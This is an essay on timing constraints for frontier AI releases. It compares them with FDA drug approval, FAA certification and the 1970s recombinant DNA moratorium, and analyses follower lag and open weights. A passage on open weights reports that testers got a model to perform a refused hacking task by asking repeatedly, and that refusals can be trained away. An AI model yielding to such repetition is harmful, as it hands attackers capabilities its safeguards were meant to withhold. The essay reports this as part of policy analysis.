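# Delaying Dangerous AI Releases: Lessons from Other Technologies

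## What it means to control the timing of a release

A timing constraint is any rule, order or agreement that sets the earliest date people may develop, publish, sell or use a technology. For example, a drug maker may not sell a new medicine until a regulator has judged the evidence. Governments, scientists and companies have tried other timing constraints on aircraft, gene splicing, encryption software and experiments that could make viruses more dangerous.

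In June 2026 the US government tried to control the timing of AI releases. It cut off foreign access to two Anthropic models, which Anthropic then took offline, and asked OpenAI to release its newest model first to customers whom officials had cleared (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*). A few months of experience with AI is too little to show whether a government can do this reliably for model after model in such a fast-moving industry. Older technologies provide most of a century of experience to judge from, provided the comparison holds.

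### Servers and downloads

Both companies make frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. Because these models are general-purpose, the skill that makes them good at repairing software also makes them good at breaking into it. A developer builds a model by adjusting an enormous set of numbers, called parameters or weights, until the model performs well. The finished model is a file of those numbers, and anyone who has the file and enough computing power can run it.

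A developer's control over a model depends largely on who has the file containing its weights. Anthropic and OpenAI keep theirs. A customer sends a request over the internet, the company's computers run the model, and only the answer comes back. The company can watch for misuse, add a filter, ban a user or switch the model off. The developer of an open-weight model gives up these controls by publishing the file for anyone to download. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes the loss as permanent because people can strip out the safeguards, pass copies around and run them on private machines that nobody monitors. A developer can train a model to refuse harmful requests before publishing it, but whoever holds the weights can often train the refusals away. When the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro refused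 a hacking task, the institute's testers got it to comply without any retraining, by asking a few more times.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes risks that spread "internationally and irreversibly once weights are released". That permanence is also much of what attracts honest users. They can keep their data on their own computers, adapt the model to their own work, and know that no supplier will alter or retire it.

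The Chinese company Moonshot put Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own servers on 23 October 2026 and promised to release the weights by 4 November, as Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*. For those twelve days, Moonshot could still have decided not to release them. Once the weights were out, neither the company nor any government could recall the model.

Withdrawal from a server has limits too. Switching a model off doesn't recall the attack code it wrote last week, and a thief who copies the weights has in effect released them. That is one reason why Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, asks for security standards to protect the weights as well as for tests of the models. (Dario Amodei is Anthropic's chief executive, and so has a commercial stake in most of what follows.)

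### What a rule can delay, and who can impose it

People use the word "pause" for several different things. The earliest is a halt to research, when nobody runs the experiment or trains the model, so the dangerous knowledge isn't produced, at least not where the halt applies. Withholding publication lets the work continue but keeps the paper, the method or the weights from circulating. Approval before sale lets the maker build the product and announce it, but not market it until a regulator judges it acceptable.

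In a staged release, a developer gives a technology to successively larger groups, with checks between the stages. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with its model Claude Mythos Preview, which it gave first to selected defenders of important software. Security researchers use coordinated disclosure, in which someone who finds a flaw in a program tells its maker privately, waits a fixed period, and then publishes the flaw without needing anyone's permission.

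Developers can combine these approaches. After the Chinese company Z.ai finished GLM-5.3, a model with strong hacking skills, it held back the weights for two weeks of further safety work while letting selected security partners use the model under controlled conditions, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The June holds in the United States most resembled staged release, since they restricted who could use finished models but didn't limit work on the next ones.

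Peers, funders and regulators can each delay a release. Peers can agree to a delay within weeks, but they have little besides reputation to hold a defector to the agreement. A funder can withhold money, which stops a university laboratory but not a company that lives on its own revenue. A regulator with a law behind it can keep any developer's product off a national market, though passing the law may take years. Amodei wants this kind of regulation for AI, modeled on the US Federal Aviation Administration. Models above a threshold of computing power would have to undergo outside testing, and the government could block or reverse a release. Reversing a release would work for a model that runs on company servers, but it would do very little about weights that others have already downloaded.

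An export authority can act much faster because its legal powers already exist. The US Commerce Department can send a single company an "is-informed" letter, telling it that specified exports now need a licence. On paper, such a rule restricts only foreign access, but Anthropic shut out everybody because it could not tell foreign users from American ones, as the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* recounts. Treaties can bind rival states and hence the developers inside them, but they are slow to negotiate, and nobody has settled how each side would verify the other's compliance with a treaty on AI.

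### Too early, then too late

There may be no good time to impose a delay. Early in a technology's life, it is easy to control, but nobody knows what harms it will cause. By the time the harms are clear, businesses and habits have grown up around it, and it is hard to change course. This is called the Collingridge dilemma, after David Collingridge, the British scholar who described it in 1980.

Amodei uses it to explain Anthropic's record. In 2023 and 2024, he says, the company expected serious dangers but did not know what form they would take, and it feared that a detailed law would impose pointless paperwork and miss the real risks. So it backed laws requiring developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests. After Mythos Preview showed that a model could build sophisticated cyberattacks on its own, Amodei began asking for binding rules, though he worried that governments' first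 steps were already at least a year behind the technology. If he is right, there was hardly any time when the danger was clear and control was still easy.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) objects to the pause proposals of 2023 on the grounds that the models of the day were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. That account is convenient for Amodei's company, which was selling models at the time. An obvious reply is that ignorance about an irreversible harm is a reason to wait, but waiting has to accomplish something. Amodei now thinks current models are rich enough to study and that the industry should slow down.

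Open weights make the second half of the dilemma worse. A technology usually becomes entrenched over years, as people build roads or factories for it, but an open-weight model becomes practically impossible to recall once enough people have downloaded it.

### The arithmetic of delay

Suppose a company is ready to release a model that can do something dangerous, such as write working cyberattacks. With no constraint, attackers can start using it that day. Now let a government hold the model for a time H, and let the nearest developer outside the rule need a time L to put out a product that can do the same. L is the follower lag. Attackers get the capability after H or after L, whichever comes first, so

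time gained ≤ min(H, L).

It is "at most" because a thief may copy the weights sooner, or an approved customer may share access.

One estimate of L for AI comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which counts the days between a publicly available closed model first reaching a given score on a common index and a major open-weight model with that score becoming downloadable. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, at a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days before. The gap looks wider for cybersecurity alone. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026), a note for the research group Epoch AI, bases the figure in its title on a comparison of GLM-5.3 with closed models.

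Thirty days is a natural length to try first, because a June 2026 executive order proposed that companies voluntarily show the government new models up to 30 days before wider release.

| Follower lag | Gained by a 30-day hold | Gained by a one-year hold | Part of the year that gains nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93 days (general ability, Raschka) | 30 days | 93 days | 272 days |
| 6 to 7 months (cybersecurity, Barry) | 30 days | 6 to 7 months | 5 to 6 months |

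The short hold keeps its full value in both rows. The long hold lasts twelve times as long but, for general ability, gains about three times as much. During the remaining nine months, attackers can use the follower's model, while the company loses sales and its customers go without the model it is holding back.

The 93-day gap includes the 29 days since Kimi's weights were released, and it will grow by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open-weight model. An official considering whether to hold back Fable 5.1 would have needed the gap on the day the weights were released, which was 64 days. If the rule bound only American companies, even 64 is too high, because Moonshot was already running Kimi on its servers twelve days earlier. The official also could not have known the gap in advance, because it varies widely between models. By Raschka's count, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was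 71 days behind at launch, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind.

Other tests give different lags. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the average gap in general ability at around three months in October 2025 and four months in early 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, matched a closed model from December 2025 overall and one from February 2026 on cybersecurity, lags of six and four months. This reverses the order in the table, so hacking skills may not always spread more slowly than other abilities. AISI tested the same model and found a lag of four months on separate hacking tasks and nearly seven on a long simulated attack against a company network, though it considers the second result weaker evidence. AISI's estimates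 in 2025 ranged from six to ten months.

AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared Kimi with Mythos 5, one of the models the US government restricted in June, on three new simulated networks. Mythos 5 dates from June and Kimi's weights from November, a lag of about five months. All of these estimates are under a year, so the conclusion about the one-year hold is the same whichever test is used.

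### When followers learn from leaders

In practice, followers study the leaders rather than working alone, as assumed so far. One method is distillation, in which a developer asks a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. The Center for AI Safety reports that Anthropic has accused the Chinese company Alibaba of illicitly extracting Claude's abilities through almost 29 million exchanges. If this kind of copying matters, holding a model back prevents the follower from learning from it, and L grows.

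A small change to the formula shows how much this could matter. If each month of the hold sets the follower back by a fraction s of a month, the bound becomes min(H, L + sH). With a lag L of three months and a hold H of twelve, the hold gains three months if s is zero, as before, six if s is a quarter, and nine if s is a half. These values of s are only illustrative. The lags above can't be used to estimate s, because they come from a period in which leaders mostly did release their models, so they already reflect whatever followers learned from those releases.

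GLM-5.3 gives some reason to think s is small, at least for hacking. Anthropic had confined Mythos Preview to trusted defenders, but Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work at Anthropic, acknowledge in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that a model with comparable skills was in general circulation within five months, which ended the company's head start. Axios reports that Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 by letting it practise cyber tasks, a method that doesn't require access to anyone else's system. However, other strong closed models were on sale throughout and Z.ai could have learned from those, so this isn't a clean test.

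The defenders used those months to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Systems remain exposed, however, until their users install the repairs. AISI also thinks of the follower lag as preparation time. A writer for Lawfare, a site on law and national security, calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and advises governments to concentrate on securing their systems. Both AISI and the writer expect the capability to spread, but they disagree about whether a few months' warning is worth the effort.

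Amodei hopes for more than a few months, and suggests that an extra year or two spent making models safer could greatly reduce the danger. Holding back a single company cannot gain that much time with lags like these, so the essay moves from commitments by one developer to coordination among democratic countries, and then between those countries and their rivals.

Those numbers suggest four questions to ask about the older cases. Is there a point at which someone can physically or legally stop the technology, such as a factory gate or a grant application? Does the rule reach everyone able to proceed? If it doesn't, the nearest capable person it misses determines the follower lag. Does the delay end on a set date, or when somebody passes a test that can be passed? What do people do with the time during the delay? The importance of each question varies by case. When only a handful of laboratories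 can do an experiment, reaching them all is fairly easy, and the argument tends to be about when they may start again.

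## Medicines and aircraft: approval before sale, from 1938

Drug makers far outnumber laboratories of that kind, yet since 1938 American law has controlled when each drug maker may sell a new medicine. Congress built the system in two steps, and each law passed only after a disaster.

In 1937 a Tennessee company introduced a liquid form of the early antibacterial drug sulfanilamide, meant to appeal to children. It had dissolved the drug in a poisonous chemical related to antifreeze and did not test the mixture before selling it. More than 100 people died, many of them children, according to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The agency could seize the remaining bottles only because the company had called the product an elixir, a word reserved for medicines containing alcohol, and it contained none.

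A bill to replace the weak drug law of 1906 was already before Congress. Ballentine (1981) writes in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* that the two sides had settled most of their arguments by 1937 but Congress had not acted, and that the deaths hastened the final vote. Cavers counts five years and one day from the bill's introduction to the last legislative step in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*.

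### Release by default

The 1938 law required a manufacturer to send the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe. The manufacturer could start selling the drug after 60 days if the agency raised no objection. The agency could extend this wait to at most 180 days, and it could refuse an application that failed to show safety. The manufacturer didn't have to show that the drug worked.

This is release by default, meaning that the product goes on sale if the regulator does nothing. It suits a small agency facing a large industry, because officials can concentrate on the applications that worry them. But a bad drug can also reach pharmacies because of a backlog. Companies had filed 13,000 applications with the FDA by 1962, according to *Part III*, a chapter of the FDA's official history.

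One of them was for thalidomide. The William S. Merrell Company applied in September 1960 to sell it as a sedative. Discover's *The Heroine of the FDA* reports that the drug was already available in some two dozen other countries. The application went to Frances Oldham Kelsey, a newly hired pharmacologist. Her supervisors expected an easy case, according to WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026). Kelsey thought the safety evidence was too thin and told Merrell that the application was incomplete. Each time the company resubmitted it, the 60 days began again. Kelsey was still asking for more evidence when doctors abroad connected thalidomide with babies born with missing or shortened limbs. Merrell withdrew the application in March 1962.

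Kelsey's delay worked partly because thalidomide was already on sale in other countries, where its effects on patients supplied the evidence her file lacked. The follower lag hardly mattered, because a pill has to pass through a pharmacy and a tablet on sale in Germany did little harm in Ohio. The drug reached Americans mainly through Merrell, which had given it to American doctors as an experimental drug, a practice the law barely regulated.

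### Release by permission

The economist Peltzman (1973) points out in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* that the FDA had kept thalidomide off the market under the old law. The U.S. Congress still changed the law with the *Drug Amendments of 1962* (1962), which forbade anyone to ship a new drug across state lines without an approval in effect. The FDA still had 180 days to approve an application or offer the company a hearing, but if it missed the deadline, the drug could no longer go on sale by default.

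A slow regulator endangers people who take bad drugs under the 1938 rule, and people who go without good ones under the 1962 rule. The second group is harder to count because nobody can say which patients would have lived if a medicine had been on sale sooner.

The amendments also required a company to supply "substantial evidence" that its drug worked, which the law defined as evidence from well-controlled investigations by qualified experts. The FDA gained authority over the trials themselves, closing the gap that had let Merrell hand out thalidomide. It could withdraw an approval after new evidence of harm, and the cabinet secretary above it could suspend one immediately if the danger was imminent. Congress told the FDA to check whether drugs it had cleared since 1938 worked.

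### What the trials must show

Before testing a drug on people, a company sends the FDA its laboratory and animal results. It may begin the trials after 30 days unless the agency objects, so the default is still to allow the drug at this stage, when few people will take it. The trials usually have three phases.

| Phase | Typical size | What the company has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 people, often healthy volunteers | Which doses people tolerate, and how the body absorbs and clears the drug |
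| 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Whether the drug shows signs of working, at what dose, and with what short-term side effects |
| 3 | About 300 to 3,000 patients | Whether it works in a controlled comparison, and what less common harms it causes |

Clinical trials release a drug in stages, with a test before each increase in exposure. In phase 3, researchers normally assign patients at random to the new drug or to a comparison treatment. Apart from the treatment, the two groups then differ only by chance, so a large enough difference in their health is evidence about the drug.

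Even a big trial can miss a rare harm. If 3,000 people take a drug and none suffers a particular side effect, statisticians can say with 95 percent confidence only that its true rate is below about 1 in 1,000. Among ten million users, there could therefore be up to about 10,000 cases. GAO's *Food And Drug Administration* (2002), a report by Congress's auditors, found that companies had withdrawn some approved drugs because of rare side effects that the trials hadn't detected. Because trials can miss such harms, the FDA keeps collecting reports of side effects after approval.

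An earlier GAO report put the average length of this process at more than a decade, including the initial laboratory work, the trials and the FDA's review. The review, which is the part the regulator most directly controls, became the target of most of the complaints.

### The price of waiting

Companies introduced an average of 41.5 entirely new medicines a year in the United States from 1951 to 1962, and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To estimate how much of that fall the 1962 law had caused, Peltzman fitted an equation to the years before the law, predicting the number of new drugs from prescriptions sold, spending on doctors, and the stock of drugs already developed. For the years after the law, the equation predicted about 41 new drugs a year, and Peltzman attributed the whole shortfall of about 25 a year to the law. After subtracting the money that patients no longer wasted on useless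 drugs, he estimated that the law's net cost was equivalent to a 5 to 10 percent tax on drug purchases.

The number of introductions clearly fell, but the cause is harder to establish. The equation uses only fifteen annual observations, and introductions had already dropped from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed, though the equation does account for that drop. Other economists wondered whether chemists had already made the easy discoveries. Companies frightened by thalidomide might also have become more cautious regardless of the law.

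Britain provides a rough check, because its companies drew on the same science and its public had lived through the same scandal. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960 and 1961, but only 0.52 times as many from 1966 to 1971. Relative to Britain, the American flow fell to 46 percent of its earlier level, which a worldwide shortage of ideas can't easily explain. Peltzman's equation implies a larger drop, with American introductions in those later years at 34 percent of the number predicted. So the law probably suppressed many drugs, though perhaps fewer than he thought. His paper also leaves the safety benefits to a longer study, although the public's alarm had been about safety.

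By the mid-1970s critics were calling the problem the "drug lag". An article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, gives the example of drugs for high blood pressure, a major cause of stroke. From 1963 to 1973 the FDA approved no new ones, while they kept appearing in Britain. The article credits new managers in one FDA division with later ending the delay, which suggests the law alone didn't determine how long Americans waited.

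The harm from waiting also varies with the disease, and in a pandemic people keep dying during the regulator's review. *Peltzman Revisited*, a later economic study, finds "unprecedented net benefits" from the accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020.

### A deadline for the regulator

Between 1980 and 1992 the FDA took about two and a half years on average to review and approve a new drug, according to Olson (2002). AIDS activists and drug companies both pressed for faster decisions. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, companies began paying fees that the FDA could spend on more reviewers. In return the agency promised to decide 90 percent of applications within six months for important advances and within twelve months for other drugs, reduced to ten after 1997. If the FDA missed a deadline, the drug still couldn't be sold without approval, but repeated lateness put the agency's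 fee income at risk.

GAO found that the median approval time for standard drugs fell from 27 months in 1993 to 14 in 2001, while the reviewing staff grew from about 1,300 to 2,300. For standard drugs with entirely new ingredients, however, the median rose from about 13 months to 20 after 1998. The FDA may meet its deadline by asking for more work, which starts another round of review, so approval can take longer than the deadline.

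GAO credits the fees with the overall speed-up, but researchers at Michigan and Harvard concluded that the program had no effect on approval times, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *PDUFA ''has no impact on approval times''* (2003). Comparing approval times before and after 1992 can't settle the disagreement, because other things changed too.

In March 2008 the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues published a study in the *New England Journal of Medicine* on whether the deadlines had made approvals less safe. They compared drugs that the FDA approved shortly before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times, counting how many later received a "black box" warning, the most serious kind on a drug label, or left the market for safety reasons. They reported that one or the other happened to 14 percent of the deadline drugs and 3 percent of the rest.

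The FDA said it couldn't reproduce the figures. Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* quotes an FDA official, Douglas Throckmorton, objecting that the agency approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline. In July Carpenter admitted missing four or five black box warnings, accused the FDA of missing others, and put the raw data online. The corrected rates were 15 percent of 88 deadline drugs and 5 percent of 226 others, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. This narrowed the gap from almost fivefold to threefold. The rates represent roughly 13 drugs and 11 drugs, so a handful of corrections could shift the result noticeably. The two sides also seem to have defined "just before" differently, because the study counted only 88 of 314 drugs as deadline approvals.

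A larger follow-up gives better evidence that the deadlines changed behavior. In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) examined 1,034 drugs approved since 1950. They estimated the chance that the FDA would approve a still-pending drug in each month of review. With a six-month deadline, that chance was eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth, then dropped nearly twelvefold by the eighth. For standard drugs, it peaked at twelve months when the deadline was twelve months, and at ten after the deadline moved to ten. It's hard to explain that pattern by anything other than the deadline.

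The link to safety is less certain. Among 337 drugs from the deadline era, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had about 3.3 times the odds of a later black box warning and 6.9 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. Carpenter and colleagues suspect that officials rush the final discussions of labels and risks. But the drugs that took reviewers until the deadline may have been more doubtful to begin with. The study adjusted for the disease, the drug's novelty and its priority status, which weakens that explanation without ruling it out. Faster access may also have helped more patients than hasty approvals hurt.

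Regulators may rush approvals even without a formal deadline. A research brief from the Cato Institute (2021) describes similar rushes around the world at the ends of months and years. One remedy it suggests is a "holding tank", in which regulators take a second look at some drugs approved in busy periods before they go on sale.

### Aircraft and the problem of checking your own work

Aircraft makers also need permission before they can sell. The main approval is the type certificate, which confirms that a design meets the safety standards of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The manufacturer must show this through engineering analysis, ground tests and test flights. Separate approvals then cover the factory and each finished plane. The standards can be very precise. For example, engineers conventionally aim to keep the probability of a failure that would destroy an airliner below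 one in a billion per hour of flight.

The FAA doesn't have enough engineers to check every component, so it authorizes employees of the manufacturer to do much of the checking on its behalf. These employees know the design better than an outsider would, but they work for a company that wants its plane on sale.

Boeing's 737 MAX shows how approval before sale can fail. The plane was an update of a 1960s design, and the FAA certified it in March 2017 after about five years of work that focused on what had changed. Its larger engines changed how it handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down by itself. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time. During development Boeing gave it more power to move the tail, and key FAA staff didn't learn of the change. Many pilots had never heard of MCAS because Boeing had left it out of their manuals.

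In October 2018 a faulty sensor reading set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight, and the plane crashed into the sea. An Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed after a similar failure in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people. Between the crashes, FAA analysts had estimated that the fleet might suffer about fifteen more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the problem, but the agency let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. China grounded the MAX the day after the second crash. The FAA grounded it two days later, after most other regulators had.

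The American grounding lasted twenty months. To end it, Boeing had to meet conditions within its reach, which were software that compared two sensors and new training for pilots. Congressional investigators blamed both Boeing and the FAA, and found that some employees checking on the agency's behalf hadn't passed on concerns they knew about. Certification had failed to keep a dangerous plane out of service, but the power to reverse it worked as soon as officials used it, because airliners have registered owners and can't fly passengers in secret.

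### The proposal for AI

In June 2026 Amodei asked Congress for a comparable system for frontier models. The testing would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could test the models itself, or it could license and inspect private testers. It could block or reverse a release only over those four risks. Legislators took up that power in bills later that year. He also wants protection against political favoritism and prompt reports of safety incidents.

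This would be release by permission, at least for a model that failed its tests. The voluntary 30-day review in the June executive order is closer to the 1938 law, since a company may go ahead once the time is up. If Congress sets a review period for AI, the most important detail will be whether a company can release a model when the period ends before testing is finished. Release by default would allow it, while release by permission would make the company wait, and the drug lag suggests that the wait could be long unless somebody puts pressure on the regulator.

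A regulator would also need to know what counts as passing. Drug reviewers can count deaths and recoveries, and aircraft engineers have the one-in-a-billion standard for catastrophic failures. AI testers can measure whether a model breaks into a simulated company network, but they can't let it help someone start an epidemic to measure the harm, and there is no agreed measure for loss of control. Drug trials are also easier to generalize from because the patients resemble those who will take the drug later, whereas a model's most dangerous users will deliberately search for requests its testers didn't try.

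Amodei's worry about detailed laws comes partly from Anthropic's safety policy, where he says requirements of little value can take up 95 percent of the compliance effort. A company can revise its policy quickly, but Congress took five years to pass the 1938 act. He therefore wants rules aimed at the dangers now visible, with tougher ones in reserve in case models come to resemble nuclear materials more than airplanes.

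Speed is an even bigger difference. The FDA's faster review takes six months, nearly three times the 64 days by which Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed the leading closed models at its release. An AI regulator could save time by testing during development, as the FAA does, instead of waiting for a finished model. But developers also change models after release, and the 737 MAX shows the risk of examining only the changes. Small updates can interact with the rest of a system in ways that regulators did not consider during the original approval.

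In the same essay, Amodei complains that drug regulators expect most candidates to fail and spend seven or eight years on them, which he fears will jam the system once AI speeds up drug discovery. The same could happen to an AI regulator. If models arrive every few weeks and each needs specialists to examine it, the agency will either develop a backlog or hand more of the work to the developers. Outside testers would be more independent than Boeing's employees were, but less independent if developers could choose and pay them.

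The comparison with medicines is weakest for foreign products. The FDA can protect American patients by keeping a foreign drug out of American pharmacies. An American regulator could likewise stop a company from selling access to a model in the United States, but an attacker abroad could still use a foreign model against American computers. Approval before sale would do more against dangers from the approved product itself, such as a widely used model acting against its users' wishes.

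### Who gains from an approval rule

Critics suspect that companies like Anthropic want regulation because it would keep competitors out. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused the company of using fear to get regulators to bend the rules in its favor. The economic reasoning behind the charge is sound, because testing costs about the same whether a product has a thousand customers or a hundred million, so it weighs more on a small company. Developing a new drug cost about $24 million by 1976, at least ten times as much as in the early 1960s, according to another article from the Cato Institute. The Michigan and Harvard researchers found no sign that the FDA's fee system favored large companies, but complying with regulation can be expensive even when the regulator is impartial.

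The usual answer is that Amodei's rule would apply only above a threshold of computing power. A company that can afford to train such a model can probably afford to have it tested, and a start-up building an app on someone else's model would be exempt. An approval rule also puts the leaders at a disadvantage, since a competitor outside the rule could catch up while Anthropic waited for permission.

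That answer works for most small companies, but less well for developers of open-weight models. Since nobody can recall published weights, a cautious regulator would have reason to demand stronger evidence before allowing their release. This might be justified on safety grounds, but it would also hold back some of Anthropic's cheapest competitors. A fixed threshold would also cover more small companies over time, because as computing gets cheaper, they will cross it with models that are far behind the frontier.

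## Recombinant DNA: a voluntary halt that became federal rules, 1973 to 1982

In July 1974, molecular biologists around the world put off some of their own experiments because eleven American colleagues asked them to. No accident had happened, and nobody could punish a refusal. Drug and aircraft makers, by contrast, wait for permission because the law requires it.

The experiments used recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. An enzyme cuts two DNA molecules to leave matching sticky ends, so a piece of one can join the other. Scientists often insert the piece into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy as they multiply. The bacteria also copy any gene on the inserted piece, and sometimes make the protein it codes for.

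The usual bacterium was *E. coli*, which biologists had worked with for decades and knew well. But it also lives in the human gut and can pass genes to other bacteria, including some that cause disease, so a dangerous gene that escaped from a laboratory in *E. coli* might spread.

That worry first arose over an experiment that the biochemist Paul Berg and a graduate student, Janet Mertz, planned at Stanford University. They meant to join SV40, a monkey virus that can cause cancer, to a virus that infects bacteria, and put the result into *E. coli*. When Mertz described the plan at a summer course in 1971, an instructor named Robert Pollack called Berg to object. Berg eventually dropped the experiment, according to Cook-Deegan's *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a history written for the US bioethics commission in 1997.

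### Eleven signatures

One scientist's restraint mattered less once the experiment became easy. In June 1973, at the Gordon Research Conference on Nucleic Acids, Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), described a much simpler way of splicing DNA that he had developed with Stanley Cohen of Stanford. The scientists there were excited, then uneasy, and voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences. Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, who chaired the meeting, drafted a letter asking for a committee to work out safety guidelines, and *Science* published it that September.

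The academy asked Berg to lead the committee. Time's *Doomsday* reports that other scientists were by then requesting plasmids for the kind of tumor-virus experiment Berg had given up. The committee met at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in April 1974. David Baltimore, one of its members, later recalled that they could sketch such frightening scenarios for certain experiments that "we didn't want to see them done at all".

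In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, published on 26 July 1974, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment. Type 1 was building new plasmids that might give bacterial strains an antibiotic resistance or toxin-making ability they didn't already have. It also covered plasmids that combined resistance to several medically useful antibiotics in ways unknown in nature. Type 2 was joining DNA from any animal virus, whether or not it caused cancer, to a plasmid or other DNA that copies itself.

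The committee asked only for careful thought before anyone spliced ordinary animal DNA into bacteria, although it warned that such DNA often contains sequences also found in tumor viruses. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace 2015), a case study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, finds that the committee kept the list short partly so that other scientists would be more likely to accept it. Berg and the others admitted they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". They asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main government funder of medical research, to set up an advisory committee, and called for an international meeting early the next year.

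### From a halt to graded permission

The meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference center on the California coast. Cook-Deegan counts 150 invited participants, including 60 from outside the United States and 16 reporters who had agreed not to file stories until the meeting ended. On the last evening, law professor Roger Dworkin alarmed many listeners by explaining what might happen to scientists and their institutions if the research hurt somebody. The next day the organizers tried to present their conclusions without a vote, but the participants insisted on one and overwhelmingly backed the conclusions. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter and then changed his mind, voted against them, as did Cohen.

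The participants decided that most of the work should resume, with precautions matched to the estimated danger. *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) described two kinds of barrier. Physical containment uses equipment and working practices to keep organisms inside the laboratory. Biological containment uses bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory, and plasmids that don't easily move into other bacteria.

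Each kind of barrier protects against failures of the other. Suppose, for illustration, that one bacterium in a thousand escapes the room and, independently, one in a million can survive outside. Only one in a billion would then escape and survive. A laboratory using a weaker strain could therefore use simpler rooms, and Berg and colleagues expected to relax the physical rules as safer strains became available.

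| Estimated risk | Example of an experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already swap genes in nature | Lab coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | Joining DNA from bacteria that don't normally swap genes, if neither is harmful | Restricted access, no sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth, safety cabinets for work that makes fine droplets |
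| Moderate | Putting DNA from mammals, birds or animal viruses into bacteria | Gloves, air pressure that keeps air flowing inward, weakened bacteria |
| High | Work that could produce a severely harmful organism | Air locks, showers on leaving, treated air and waste, bacteria proven unable to spread |

Some experiments stayed off limits even in the best laboratories. These included cloning DNA from highly dangerous microbes, cloning toxin genes, and growing more than ten liters of bacteria that could make a harmful product. For everything else, scientists now had a list of what they needed to build or buy before going ahead. The organizers said the standards should be strictest at the start and change as knowledge improved.

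NIH's new Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee met immediately after Asilomar and adopted the conference's draft as interim rules for federally funded research. NIH issued full guidelines on 23 June 1976, with four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4. They were stricter than Asilomar in at least one respect. The Asilomar organizers had put primate DNA in the moderate class, but the NIH rules required a P4 laboratory, the equivalent of a military biological warfare facility, for natural human DNA, according to Stern (1995) in *Incentives and Focus in University and Industrial Research*.

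Writers give different lengths for the halt because it ended gradually. The original request lasted seven months, until Asilomar. Stern counts two years, until the guidelines came out and work resumed at full speed. Biologists used the time to improve related techniques. Two groups, one led by Walter Gilbert at Harvard, found fast ways to sequence DNA. At MIT, Har Gobind Khorana finished building a working gene from chemicals, a job that had taken 24 postdoctoral researchers nine years.

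### Why scientists waited

Nobody has found a violation of the voluntary halt. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls it "universally observed", which may be too strong, because nobody was inspecting laboratories. But the field was small enough that gossip could have exposed some violations, and many scientists disliked the halt and had a motive to point out cheating.

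Physicists had tried something similar in 1939, when Leo Szilard asked colleagues to stop publishing on nuclear fission. Some refused. Aidinoff and Kaiser add in *We've Been Here Before* that when American papers on fission later became scarce, Soviet physicists inferred that the subject was important and pressed their government to act.

The biologists had several advantages. Berg's committee included the inventors of the splicing method and some of the most eminent people in the field, so the scientists most likely to do the experiments first had agreed to hold off. The request covered only a few kinds of experiment. Scientists were to wait until somebody had evaluated the hazards, which was a vague condition, but they knew that a meeting would take up the question within months.

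Funding also gave scientists a reason to comply, though mostly after the voluntary halt. LeRoy Walters, a bioethicist who served on the NIH committee, writes in the foreword to the memoir of Donald Fredrickson, then the director of NIH, that most of the funding was federal. A scientist who ignored the 1976 guidelines could lose it. NIH hadn't made that threat during the halt, but scientists could guess that it would review their next grant applications. They also feared that Congress would write rules for them if they didn't write their own.

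### A city makes its own rules

The NIH rules applied to people who took NIH money, and the public had played little part in writing them. The evening federal officials announced the rules, Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a public hearing on the experiments that Harvard and MIT wanted to do in the city. The city council imposed its own moratorium and appointed a review board made up mostly of nonscientists.

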